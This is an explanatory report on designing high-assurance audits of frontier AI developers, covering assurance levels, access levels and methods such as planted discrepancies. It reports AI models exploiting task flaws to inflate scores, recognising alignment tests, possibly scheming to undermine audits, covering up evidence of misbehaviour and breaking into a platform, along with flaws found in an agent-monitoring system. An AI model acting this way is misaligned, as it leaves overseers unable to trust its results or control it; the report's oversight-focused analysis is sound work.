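# Designing High-Assurance Audits of Frontier AI Developers

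## What a high-assurance audit has to establish

An audit of a frontier AI developer is an independent check of the company's practices and its claims about the safety and security of its systems. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. The auditors use evidence the public never sees, such as internal test results, training records, notes on release decisions and interviews with staff. The conclusion of a high-assurance audit has to be credible even to a reader who suspects the company of leaving things out. At the highest level of assurance, it has to be credible even to a reader who suspects the company of deliberately deceiving the auditors. Nobody has yet completed an audit of either kind.

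Much of the vocabulary comes from *Frontier AI Auditing*, a long paper published in January 2026. In it, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) defined the terms, proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), and guessed what each level would cost and when it might become possible. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, published it alongside the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank that he cofounded. AVERI aims to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal" (Brundage, *The Launch of AVERI*), so the paper is advocacy as well as analysis. The paper's coauthors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which already test models for developers, and of the AI Underwriting Company, which also funds AVERI (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent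 safety audits*, 2026). The definitions are useful, even though people who might carry out audits or base insurance on them helped draw up the scale.

### Audit, evaluation and verification

Verification means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used to train a model. Evaluation is any work that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or an organisation, such as testing how well a model finds flaws in software. An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. A frontier AI audit has to include both evaluation and verification, and it has to draw on deep access to non-public information. A team that runs excellent tests on a public chatbot has done an evaluation, but it may not have verified anything about the company.

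Everyday usage distinguishes less strictly between auditors and evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) described evaluators as the professionals who audit AI systems. In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). That wording does not specify whether a company will hire an auditor or an evaluator, or how much the outsider will be allowed to see.

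Checking claims isn't enough either, because a company can claim very little. If a developer states only that it thought about safety before a release, an auditor can confirm this and the public is no better off. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge what a developer does against its own safety policies, the law and industry best practice. They want these judgements to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security failures, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence.

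### The gap that published documents leave

Without audits, customers and governments simply have to trust the labs, as The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* put it. The public relies mostly on what developers write about themselves. The main documents are system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and risks that companies publish with a release. A reader often can't tell from a system card exactly how the company ran a test, whether the result carries over to other conditions, or whether somebody softened or dropped a bad result. Outside testers fill only a little of this gap. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025, most testers had the same access as any ordinary user, and some system cards didn't even name the testers. Testers with more access usually worked under confidential contracts that left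 the company considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of their work.

A developer's own safety staff see far more than any of these outsiders, but they work for a company that wants to release its models. Managers under a deadline can press them to narrow a test or sign off early, and a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts without anyone acting in bad faith. There is also some direct evidence that in-house testing misses things. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. This evidence is limited, and it comes from companies that agreed to the tests.

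Companies can't simply publish everything, because some of the evidence is commercially valuable and some would be dangerous in the wrong hands. For example, a full account of how a company thinks someone might use its model to make a biological weapon would also give hints to anyone trying to make one. Much of the evidence would also mean little to non-specialists. The hidden share will probably grow, because a developer may keep its most dangerous systems for internal use or for a few selected customers, where the public can't test them. The remaining option is the arrangement other industries use, in which an outsider examines the confidential evidence and reports a conclusion that everyone else can rely on.

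### Why a sound test of one model can mislead about the company

Tests of AI models have well-known weaknesses. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that results are hard to generalize beyond the particular settings tested. But even an auditor who judges a model correctly from a flawless test can be wrong about its developer. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion that comes from treating a part as if it were enough to judge the whole, and they describe four ways it can happen.

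Even if a developer's flagship chatbot passes every test, any of its other systems may be riskier. These can include unreleased research models, preview builds for partners, versions customised for single clients, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Readers would therefore be misled if they took an accurate finding about the chatbot as a finding about the company.

A chatbot can also change when its underlying model doesn't. Its behavior depends on its standing instructions, filters, tools, and memory, and on the rules that decide which model handles a request. If engineers switch on a new tool or loosen a filter after an audit, people are no longer using the configuration that was audited.

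A system can also be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still help with the same project when a user spreads it over several conversations, or when software combines many of the model's actions into a long task. Conversely, a model that tends to deceive its users may pose little risk inside strong controls, so an alarming result from testing the model without those controls can be as misleading as a reassuring one.

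Security is the clearest example, because a company may guard its public interface well and leave its training machines, or the storage that holds its model weights, much less protected. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without any of the safeguards the auditors tested. At least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen, according to the paper, and the true number is probably higher.

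Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the company as a whole. Lead auditors would examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and how the company uses it, and governance, which covers who decides on a release, who is responsible for what, and whether staff cut corners. Evidence about governance also helps an auditor decide how much to trust the other evidence, since it shows who wrote a document and under what pressure.

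Auditing the whole company addresses the right question, but with less precise methods. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate and one of the paper's coauthors, told NPR that every step outward, from a model to a system to many interacting agents, adds more sources of variance. "It's a mess," she said. Records and interviews can make up for some of the lost precision, but no one has shown how to combine them with test results into a single dependable judgement, and the paper lists this as research still to do.

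### The four assurance levels

The AAL scale describes how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. It doesn't grade the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor. At higher levels, auditors get more time and see more, so they take less on trust. A trust assumption is anything the auditor hasn't checked that must be true for the conclusion to hold. This is why the last row of the table is the one to read first.

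In the table, black-box access means that an auditor can only send queries to a model and read the answers. Grey-box access also lets the auditor see some of the model's internals and records, and white-box access gives full access to its weights, training data and records. Compute accounting means checking a developer's computing power against the uses it declares. Hardware attestation is a signed statement from a chip about what software it is running.

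| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| **Access** | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with the option of switching safety filters off; a limited set of internal documents | Grey-box access to key systems; safety documents, incident history, samples of training logs; interviews across departments | White-box access to all models; every company activity presumed in scope; detailed logs and compute accounting | Full view of systems, hardware and governance, backed by hardware attestation and cryptographic logs |
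| **Auditors can detect** | Some honest errors about the audited system; whether serious compliance work exists | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs, if the compute accounting is adequate | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs, as far as the verification equipment reaches |
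| **Auditors cannot detect** | Most deliberate deception; risks elsewhere in the company | Problems in unsampled areas; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Extremely sophisticated deception through compromised monitoring or collusion between several parties | Evasion techniques that the designers never thought of; tampered hardware supply chains; unknown flaws in cryptographic tools |
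| **Who audits** | An outside evaluation organisation | An accredited evaluation organisation, with specialist subcontractors where needed | Several accredited auditors on multi-year terms; an oversight body that reads the unredacted reports | Accredited lead auditors with subcontractors; probably governments as well |
| **Trust assumptions** | The company's written statements are true; the tested system matches the one in use | The sampled areas are representative; the company is not actively deceiving the auditors | The monitoring works; at least one auditor is honest and competent | The hardware and cryptography are sound; nobody is using an unforeseen evasion |

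AAL-1 is roughly the best of current practice. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. The black-box label is a little misleading, because auditors also get the model's written-out reasoning and its logits (the raw scores behind each word it picks), both of which the paper's own glossary classes as grey-box access. AAL-2 corresponds to what financial auditors call reasonable assurance, and higher levels demand more confidence than that. AAL-4 is modeled on the verification of arms control treaties, where inspectors assume that the other side will cheat if it can.

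For now the paper recommends AAL-1 as a floor for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The levels are easiest to understand by comparing what the same conclusion would mean at each one. Suppose an audit report concludes, much like a sample the paper gives for any audit report, that the auditors agree with the company that the risk from its models is currently low. At AAL-1, this means that the auditors spent some weeks testing one system and reading what the company gave them, and found nothing to contradict its account. They have not verified its statements about how it trained the model. At AAL-2, the auditors can add that they repeated the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for this deployment. In the paper's example for AAL-3, the auditors have "continuous visibility into all major training runs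 and deployments", and they report that compute accounting has ruled out undisclosed runs above an agreed threshold.

An AAL-1 auditor reports on what she is shown, but an AAL-3 auditor must also assert that there are no hidden training runs above a set threshold. No number of good tests on known models can support that claim. The claim doesn't cover runs below the threshold, so whoever sets the threshold decides how much hidden training is acceptable.

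### Costs and dates, as guessed in January 2026

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more. For AAL-3 or AAL-4 they expect several million dollars a year. They attach very high uncertainty to all of these figures, and the estimate for the upper levels looks low. According to Fortune, AVERI wants $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, or roughly $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, $5 million a year pays for about eleven people, who at AAL-3 would have to monitor everything a frontier developer does. Automation may greatly increase how much they can cover, and an audit of that scope would depend on it.

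The dates are also guesses. In January 2026, the paper described AAL-1 as already achievable and AAL-2 as achievable by early to mid-2026, given investment in standard methods and in ways of protecting the companies' intellectual property. It described AAL-3 as possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but it also called AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible with the means then available. Because an AAL-3 engagement lasts several years, early 2027 can only be when one could start. The trials that OpenAI and Anthropic hosted in 2026, with outside assessors working inside the companies, were steps toward AAL-3 but fell well short of it.

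### What holds back the upper levels

The hardest problem is completeness. Evidence is complete when it leaves out nothing that would change the conclusion, and an auditor can't establish this by studying the evidence more closely. An auditor with perfect access to forty models learns nothing from them about a forty-first that nobody mentioned. Small omissions can also matter. If someone disables a safety feature, or carries the model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, the company's overall risk changes while almost all of its records stay the same. An omission may be a mistake or a deliberate deception. The auditor's task is similar in both cases, though a deceiver will also try to hide the traces.

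The deceiver could also be an AI system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AI systems were at least a few months away from being able to scheme in sophisticated ways to undermine an audit, and those months have passed. Jefferson Public Radio reported that AI agents attacked business and government websites in 2026 during tests of their hacking ability. These attacks make it harder to assume that a system under test will stay inside the test, though they don't show that any model has deceived an auditor. To help close the gap, Brundage and colleagues suggest using human sources, for example by rewarding employees who report an omission, and compute accounting, which limits how large a hidden model could be.

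Even if auditors get a complete picture on a given day, it starts to go out of date immediately. A configuration change can take effect almost instantly, and an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. High assurance therefore needs continuous monitoring, with signals that alert auditors when a condition behind their conclusion no longer holds. Other industries have schemes like this, but their products change less often, and AI auditors haven't agreed on how big a change must be before it voids a finding. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* also describes systems that evolve faster than the methods for evaluating them. Auditors may therefore have to monitor new systems with tests built for older ones.

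Showing evidence also conflicts with protecting secrets, a problem arms control negotiators call the transparency-security trade-off. The records that would convince a sceptic are often the ones a thief or rival would most like to have, or are hard to separate from such material. Developers have a selfish reason to withhold these records, but they also have a good one, because every auditor who learns how a company stores its weights is another person a foreign intelligence service could approach. Companies can vet auditors strictly and divide the secrets among them so that no one person holds everything. Alternatively, engineers can build tools that prove a particular fact, such as that a data centre is still running the audited model, without revealing anything else.

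These difficulties make one another worse. An auditor who wants to get closer to completeness has to ask for more access, which puts more secrets at risk. Monitoring prolongs that exposure for years. If the company responds by narrowing access, the auditor has to rely again on the trust assumptions that the audit was supposed to remove.

### What the paper asks of trials

Practical trials are needed to find out how far these conflicts can be resolved. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the companies closest to the state of the art work with auditors, researchers and governments to begin early trials of AAL-3, and later of AAL-4. These companies should go first because their systems will be the first to pose the greatest risks.

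The paper sets three tasks for the trials. The first is to test procedural methods that need no new technology and could support AAL-3 today. Some of these won't scale because they depend on intensive vetting of everyone involved, but a trial with a handful of cleared people can still show whether they work. The second is to try technical methods in realistic settings and find out how far current tools fall short of what a frontier-scale company would require. These methods include cryptographic evidence of how a company trained a model, privacy-preserving AI tools that run on the company's own servers, and detection of changes to internally deployed systems. The third is to document what worked and what didn't, so that others can learn the minimum access an auditor needs, which assumptions remained, and what the practical obstacles were.

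## Planning a trial: claims, evidence and tests of the method

Auditors need to decide before a trial what "working" would mean so that they can document what worked. Their plan starts with a claim, which they split into parts they can check. For each part, they name the evidence and the method of checking. They also list what they will still take on trust and write down what would count as failure. They should do most of this before anyone opens a company record, because afterwards they will know which choices favour which answer.

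### Choosing a claim

A claim is useful for a trial if it could be false and the company keeps records that could show this. "We take safety seriously" meets neither condition. A better claim is "every training run above an agreed size in the last quarter went through safety review", because a single unreviewed run would refute it. It also concerns what the company did, so auditors can investigate it without first working out how well tests predict a model's behaviour.

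OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state which claim a test was meant to support and what evidence they have that the result is valid. The playbook covers claims about what a model can do, how robust a safeguard is, and how models compare. An auditor could not learn from any such test whether staff held a review before starting a training run.

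Developers have begun to propose what outsiders should check. In September 2026 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Two months later the company announced its first four assessments. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Testing the claim about training runs would be such a check. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own metrics and criteria, because a company that draws the scope narrowly can technically keep its commitments while leaving the serious risks unexamined.

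Auditors can also find claims in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, says a reviewer looks for specific claims, the evidence behind them, the underlying assumptions, and the conditions under which the claims hold. These elements make up most of an audit plan. An auditor can start with the top claim, for example that a model can't meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon, and then identify the smaller claims that support it. The best one to test is usually the one that would undermine most of the argument if it were false. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at AAL-2 to verify most or all of a safety case, and at AAL-3 to verify every material part directly.

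Safety cases will probably include more claims about procedure in future. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that developers could concentrate on testing models as long as they could argue that the models were unable to do serious harm. This argument weakens as models cross higher capability thresholds. The developer then has to argue that its controls work, so it matters whether anyone skipped a review.

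The company writes its own safety case, so the document contains no claims about risks that nobody there thought of or that somebody preferred not to raise. Auditors should therefore add their own claims to those they take from the safety case, and the company's past incidents are a good place to look for them.

### Splitting the claim into parts

The auditors and the company have to agree on several definitions before they can test the claim about training runs. They need to decide whether a run that began in an earlier quarter counts, and whether further training of an existing model is a new run or part of the old one. They also need to decide what "went through" means. A run that was refused at review still went through the process, but the claim would be worth little if the company then trained the model anyway.

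With the definitions settled, the claim splits into five parts.

| Part to check | Evidence and method | Still taken on trust | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's list of runs is complete | Compare the list with records of how the company used its computing power | The auditors know about all the computing power | A large use of computing power that no declared activity explains |
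| The stated size of each run is right | Recalculate sizes from hardware logs, including those of runs listed as just below the threshold | The logs are genuine | A run above the threshold that the company listed as smaller |
| Each large run had a review before it started | Match dated review records to launch records | Nobody wrote or backdated the records later | A missing review, or one dated after the launch |
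| The reviewers considered the run that took place | Compare the plan they saw with the final settings and the log of changes | The log includes every important change | A major change that nobody sent back for review |
| The reviewers could have stopped the run | Read decision records; interview reviewers separately | Staff speak freely | Reviewers had no power to refuse, or managers overruled them without a recorded reason |

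All five parts have to be true, so the conclusion is only as strong as the weakest of them. The word "every" depends on the first part, the completeness of the list. Compute accounting can help check this, though it relies on a large trust assumption. Auditors may be tempted to spend most of their time matching reviews to launches instead, because the evidence there is tidy and the answer is usually yes or no.

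*We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, explains that developers often intervene during a training run when they see something undesirable, for example by going back to an earlier version of the model or adding new training data. Apollo proposes that developers record what they saw and what they did each time. An auditor could use that record to tell whether the reviewers had approved something close to the run that the company eventually completed.

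### Fixing the criteria in advance

OpenAI's playbook illustrates why evaluators have to set the criteria before they see the results. METR measured the length of software tasks, in human working time, that GPT-5.4 could complete. The first estimate was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had sometimes exploited flaws in the tasks instead of doing the work, and when METR stopped counting those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An evaluator who chose the scoring rule after seeing both estimates would also be choosing the result. METR (2026) had the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, where the measurement depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated cheating.

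Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, a scientific practice in which researchers write down their questions, measurements and criteria for success before they know any results. For the training-run claim, auditors could decide in advance that a review finished a day after launch counts as a failure, whatever the reason, and that a short technical test of the machines doesn't count as a training run. Either rule might be debatable, but readers can see that nobody chose it to fit the results.

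The plan also needs a verdict for cases where the evidence is insufficient. If the company refuses to show a record without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. If the company has a good reason, the auditors should mark that part "undetermined" rather than passed.

The plan should also include stopping rules. The auditors might halt the trial if secrets leak, or interrupt it if they find a danger the company must address immediately. A single unreviewed run disproves the claim, but the auditors should keep going. Otherwise they wouldn't know whether the company had missed one review or ten, and they would learn little about their own method.

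All this planning can make an audit rigid. Auditors often learn what they should have asked only after they have started, and Brundage and colleagues want them to be free to change the scope. Auditors can plan and still change the scope if they date each change and report the questions they fixed in advance separately from the ones they added later.

### A clean report doesn't prove that the method works

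A trial produces findings about both the company and the method. Suppose a developer has left one large run off its list. Auditors whose method catches 90% of such omissions would issue a clean report 10% of the time, while those whose method catches 30% would do so 70% of the time. The two reports might be identical, and a reader couldn't tell from either how likely the auditors had been to notice a missing run.

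An assessor who finds no problem and concludes that there probably isn't one has to claim that the assessment would have found it. An essay from Redwood Research calls this a reliability claim. Anthropic relied on such a claim when it concluded, with only moderate confidence, that its model Mythos Preview probably "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". METR relied on a similar claim in its first Frontier Risk Report. The Redwood essay argues that current assessments are less reliable than developers claim.

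OpenAI's playbook describes a test by Apollo Research in which GPT-5.5 had an incentive to do badly on purpose, because a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly. But in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none of the control samples. These signs make the correct answers weaker evidence of good behaviour than they would otherwise have been.

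After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the outside researchers who investigated had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the output of these agents was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". This is a warning for anyone who hopes that automation will make large audits affordable, but it doesn't show how often the agents miss something. Measuring that requires cases where somebody already knows the right answer.

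### Planting discrepancies

With the company's consent, a small team can create such cases by preparing false or incomplete records and mixing them into the evidence that the auditors will examine. For the training-run claim, the team might remove a review, change a launch date, or leave a run off the list. The auditors know that the team has planted discrepancies, but not how many or where. After they submit their findings, the team reveals the discrepancies and counts how many the auditors caught.

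The team should plant discrepancies only in copies of the records, so that nobody at the company acts on a false entry. Before the audit begins, it should also give a third party a sealed list of the planted discrepancies. Without that list, a company that had skipped a review could later claim that the gap was planted. The people who prepare the discrepancies should not help judge the findings.

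The plan should also limit how many sound records the auditors may flag as suspicious. A team that flags every record will find every planted discrepancy, but its findings will be useless.

Suppose the auditors find 18 of 20 discrepancies, or 90%. With only 20 cases, a mediocre method could do that well by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 68% to about 99%. If the true rate were at the lower end, the auditors would find 18 or more only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, they would find 18 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with a method that misses anywhere from almost none to almost a third of such discrepancies.

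A method that finds all 20 discrepancies may still miss others. If it catches each discrepancy with probability p, it catches all 20 with probability p²⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.86. A perfect score therefore gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 86% for the detection rate. To raise that bound to 95%, the auditors would have to find 59 out of 59, and to raise it to 99%, 299 out of 299. No developer is likely to have enough large training runs in a quarter to hide 299 discrepancies.

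Twenty cases are still enough to expose a bad method. If the pass mark is 18 out of 20, a method that catches half of all discrepancies would pass about once in 5,000 trials, one that catches 80% about one time in five, and one that catches 95% about nine times in ten. Auditors can calculate these probabilities before the trial and decide whether the error rates are acceptable.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent and similar in difficulty. If ten of the planted cases are gaps in the same log, auditors will find all ten or none, depending on whether they check that log against another source. The ten cases then provide little more information than one would.

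### Are planted cases too easy?

Planted violations may well be easier to find than real ones. The planting team has a few weeks and no strong motive, whereas someone hiding a training run may have months to make the surrounding records agree. The auditors also know that there is something to find, so they may search harder than in an ordinary audit. Alex Mallen warned NPR that test results may not carry over to other settings, and this applies to tests of auditors as well as tests of models.

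The planting team can reduce the problem by copying real failures, including ones that the company found in its own records and has since corrected. It can ask people who know the audit plan to design the harder cases. It can also grade the cases by difficulty, so that the auditors report a detection rate for each grade instead of a single average that could overstate how well they detect hard cases. Separate rates require more cases, because detecting all 5 cases in the hardest grade gives a lower bound of about 55% on the detection rate for that grade.

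Planted cases can also be harder to detect than real ones. A real hidden run uses chips and electricity, and several engineers would normally know about it, while a gap planted in a list may leave no other trace.

When the concern is deliberate deception, readers should treat the detection rate for planted cases as a rough ceiling on the rate for real concealment. Missing the easy cases points to a serious weakness in the auditors' method. Finding the hard ones shows that auditors can catch what a cooperative team managed to invent, so the list of trust assumptions should include the assumption that real concealment is no harder to find. At AAL-4, planted cases alone are not enough evidence to accept that assumption.

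### Repeating the audit and attacking the tools

A second team can repeat the audit without anyone planting anything. If it follows the same written procedure with the same records and reaches a different answer, the instructions were vague or somebody was careless. If it chooses its own procedure, a disagreement may reveal a weakness in the original method. The Frontier Model Forum reports that people who rerun model tests often find mistakes in the original work, or find that small changes in wording alter the result. It also warns that reruns are expensive, that they may need a nearly identical version of the model, and that a model's output varies from one attempt to the next. Records of last quarter's training runs won't vary if the company preserves them for the second team.

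The overlap between the teams' findings gives a rough estimate of how many problems both teams missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish. Suppose one team finds 12 real problems, the other finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second team found 8 of the first team's 12, or two thirds. If its 10 findings are also two thirds of the total, there are about 15 problems. Together the teams have found 14, so they have probably missed one.

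This estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same things. For example, if they rely on the same faulty log, they may agree perfectly and both be wrong. For AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues therefore ask for several teams with no shared dependencies, which in practice means different people, tools and sources of evidence.

They also want independent experts to attack the verification tools, since an auditor who relies on a monitoring system needs to know whether it can fail without anyone noticing. In a similar exercise between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents, and they found several new vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The exercise also tested the access arrangement. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability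 that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. A trial plan should set aside time for a second round of attacks to test whether the repairs work.

### Starting small

No company is likely to open all its records to auditors using an untested method, but auditors can't develop the method without seeing some records. Apollo Research calls this a chicken-and-egg situation and suggests expanding the audits gradually. Auditors would first test saved versions of a model from different points in its training, then inspect the training data, and then review the developer's decisions during the run. They could begin with an old training run, or with only the data from between two consecutive saved versions, to limit the risk to the company's secrets.

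That order makes sense for Apollo's main concern, models that hide their aims. For a claim about procedure, it may be better to start with the decisions. Apollo itself thinks reviewing decisions would expose fewer secrets than inspecting training data. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as cheaper and less disruptive than model audits, and the conclusions of governance audits go out of date more slowly.

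For the training-run claim, a first stage could take a few weeks and cover one finished run of one model. The auditors would check the run's size, its review and any later changes, and find out whether the records are good enough to use. In a second stage, they would examine every run on the company's list for a whole quarter, with planted discrepancies and a second team. They would test whether the list is complete only in a third stage, which would cover the whole company. Until then, they can report only on the runs they were shown, and any statement about "every" run should say so.

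A company that starts with a small trial may never go further. OpenAI and the evaluation group Transluce have planned a six-week assessment and share an "intent" to follow it with about eight weeks of broader access in early 2027, according to the announcement that thezvi quotes. An intention is easy to drop when a release is due. The two sides could instead agree at the outset that the company will open the next stage by a stated date if the auditors find at least 18 of the 20 planted discrepancies, stay within the limit on false alarms and leak nothing.

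## How much access auditors need

An auditor needs more evidence whenever everything she has seen so far would look the same if a claim were false. For example, a user who asks how to grow pathogens gets no help from a model that knows nothing about it, or from one that knows a lot but refuses to discuss it. To tell the two models apart, the auditor needs a version that the developer hasn't trained to refuse. To check a claim about the developer's conduct, she needs records and interviews instead.

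*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists the options for evaluators' access in detail, separating what evaluators can do with a model from what the company tells them about it and how long they have. The list is meant for tests of dangerous capabilities, so it leaves out most of the company-wide evidence that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see.

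### From queries to weights

An auditor who can only query a model can prove that it does something harmful by finding one example, but can't prove that it never does, because there are too many possible prompts to try. An auditor who can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, can sometimes see whether the model was unable to do a task or chose not to.

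Auditors who have access to versions without safeguards can test the model separately from its protections. Developers often keep a "helpful-only" version, which they haven't trained to refuse harmful requests, and they can switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers. Without both, it is hard to check a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability, because a low score on the protected product may only mean that the filters worked during the test.

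Output probabilities help auditors measure rare behaviour. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Suppose a model would give one particular dangerous answer to a prompt once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who samples 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, and she would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the company lets her read the log-probabilities (the logarithms of these probabilities), she can calculate how likely the answer is in a single pass through the model. But she has to guess the exact wording first, and the same dangerous content can be worded in countless ways.

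Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on examples the auditor chooses. If a model is doing badly on purpose or has learned to hide an ability, brief training may bring the ability back. If its scores stay low after a serious attempt at fine-tuning, the claim that it lacks the ability becomes much more believable. Fine-tuning can also make the original model look more capable than it was, because the extra training may add an ability it lacked.

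The deepest access is to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. Auditors can train a probe, a small program that reads activations, to detect whether the model internally represents its situation as a test. Gradients, which show how the output would shift if the input or the weights changed slightly, also let auditors search for weaknesses much faster than they could by guessing prompts. Charnock and colleagues point out that auditors don't need a copy of the weights for such analyses, because they can run them through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

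### Records and people

A developer may say that it removed dangerous biology papers from its training data. Auditors can test what the model knows about biology, but it could lack that knowledge for other reasons, and the tests might not detect a few leftover papers. Auditors need to search the data, or at least have someone run their searches for them. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that had given outside evaluators more than a high-level description of the topics and sources in its training data.

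Auditors need a monitoring system's logs as well as its source code, because without the logs they could certify a well-designed system that someone had switched off. The logs also have to be protected from tampering by the AI systems they record. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged developers to treat the tools that monitor these systems as security-critical. Auditors therefore need to know who could alter a log, including any AI agents with access to the company's servers.

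Governance records show who approved a release and what they had read beforehand. Internal messages are useful because people usually write them without an auditor in mind. A formal record may show that a reviewer approved a run, while her messages from the same afternoon show that she had asked for another week and been refused. Interviews can explain such a gap, or reveal one that nobody wrote down, provided no manager is in the room. According to thezvi, OpenAI's first embedded assessors will see source code and training data but not the company's Slack messages.

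A company's answers to an auditor are a limited form of access. In one evaluation, OpenAI formally attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This gave METR some context, but readers had to trust OpenAI's comparison because METR couldn't repeat it.

### Access levels and assurance levels

Charnock and colleagues group the options into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. They match these to three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which describes how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The matching is their interpretation of the code. The last row of the table follows from the access in the rows above it.

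| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What auditors can do with the model** | Query it, with filters on or off; read its chain of thought; test saved versions and helpful-only versions | Also fine-tune it, change how it picks tokens, and read log-probabilities and filter responses | Also read and change activations, use gradients, and fine-tune it towards any goal they define |
| **What the company tells them** | System prompt, topics in the training data, a description of the safeguards, assertions about internal tests | Also tool settings and the methods behind internal tests | Also the contents of the datasets, full internal test reports, filter thresholds, rules for staff access |
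| **Time** | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| **Claims that become checkable** | The safeguards stop known attacks; the model has no obvious dangerous ability | The ability stays absent after serious attempts to bring it out | The company reported its own tests accurately; the model's internal states fit its outward behaviour |

Despite its similar name to AAL-3, AL3 describes access to a single model. It doesn't include interviews, minutes of release decisions or accounts of computing power, so AL3 alone doesn't cover even what Brundage and colleagues want for AAL-2. An AAL-3 audit would need something like AL3 access to every model, and access to the records and people that AL3 leaves out.

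Charnock and colleagues count access to a model's chain of thought as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues class it as grey-box. An audit report should therefore list each thing the auditors could do, because "black-box access" might or might not include seeing the chain of thought.

The Code of Practice's 20 working days are more than most evaluators get. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the dates. METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. Giving evaluators long internal reports won't help much if they don't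 have time to read them. With a longer period, though, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version the evaluators didn't test.

### Evidence that access changes the findings

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues against relying on queries. One of its reasons, which Charnock and colleagues repeat, is that black-box methods had proved unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. If the trigger is an odd string of characters, a tester who can only send prompts has to find it by chance. Stephen Casper also coauthored the papers on access levels and assurance levels, so the three papers are not independent endorsements of deeper access.

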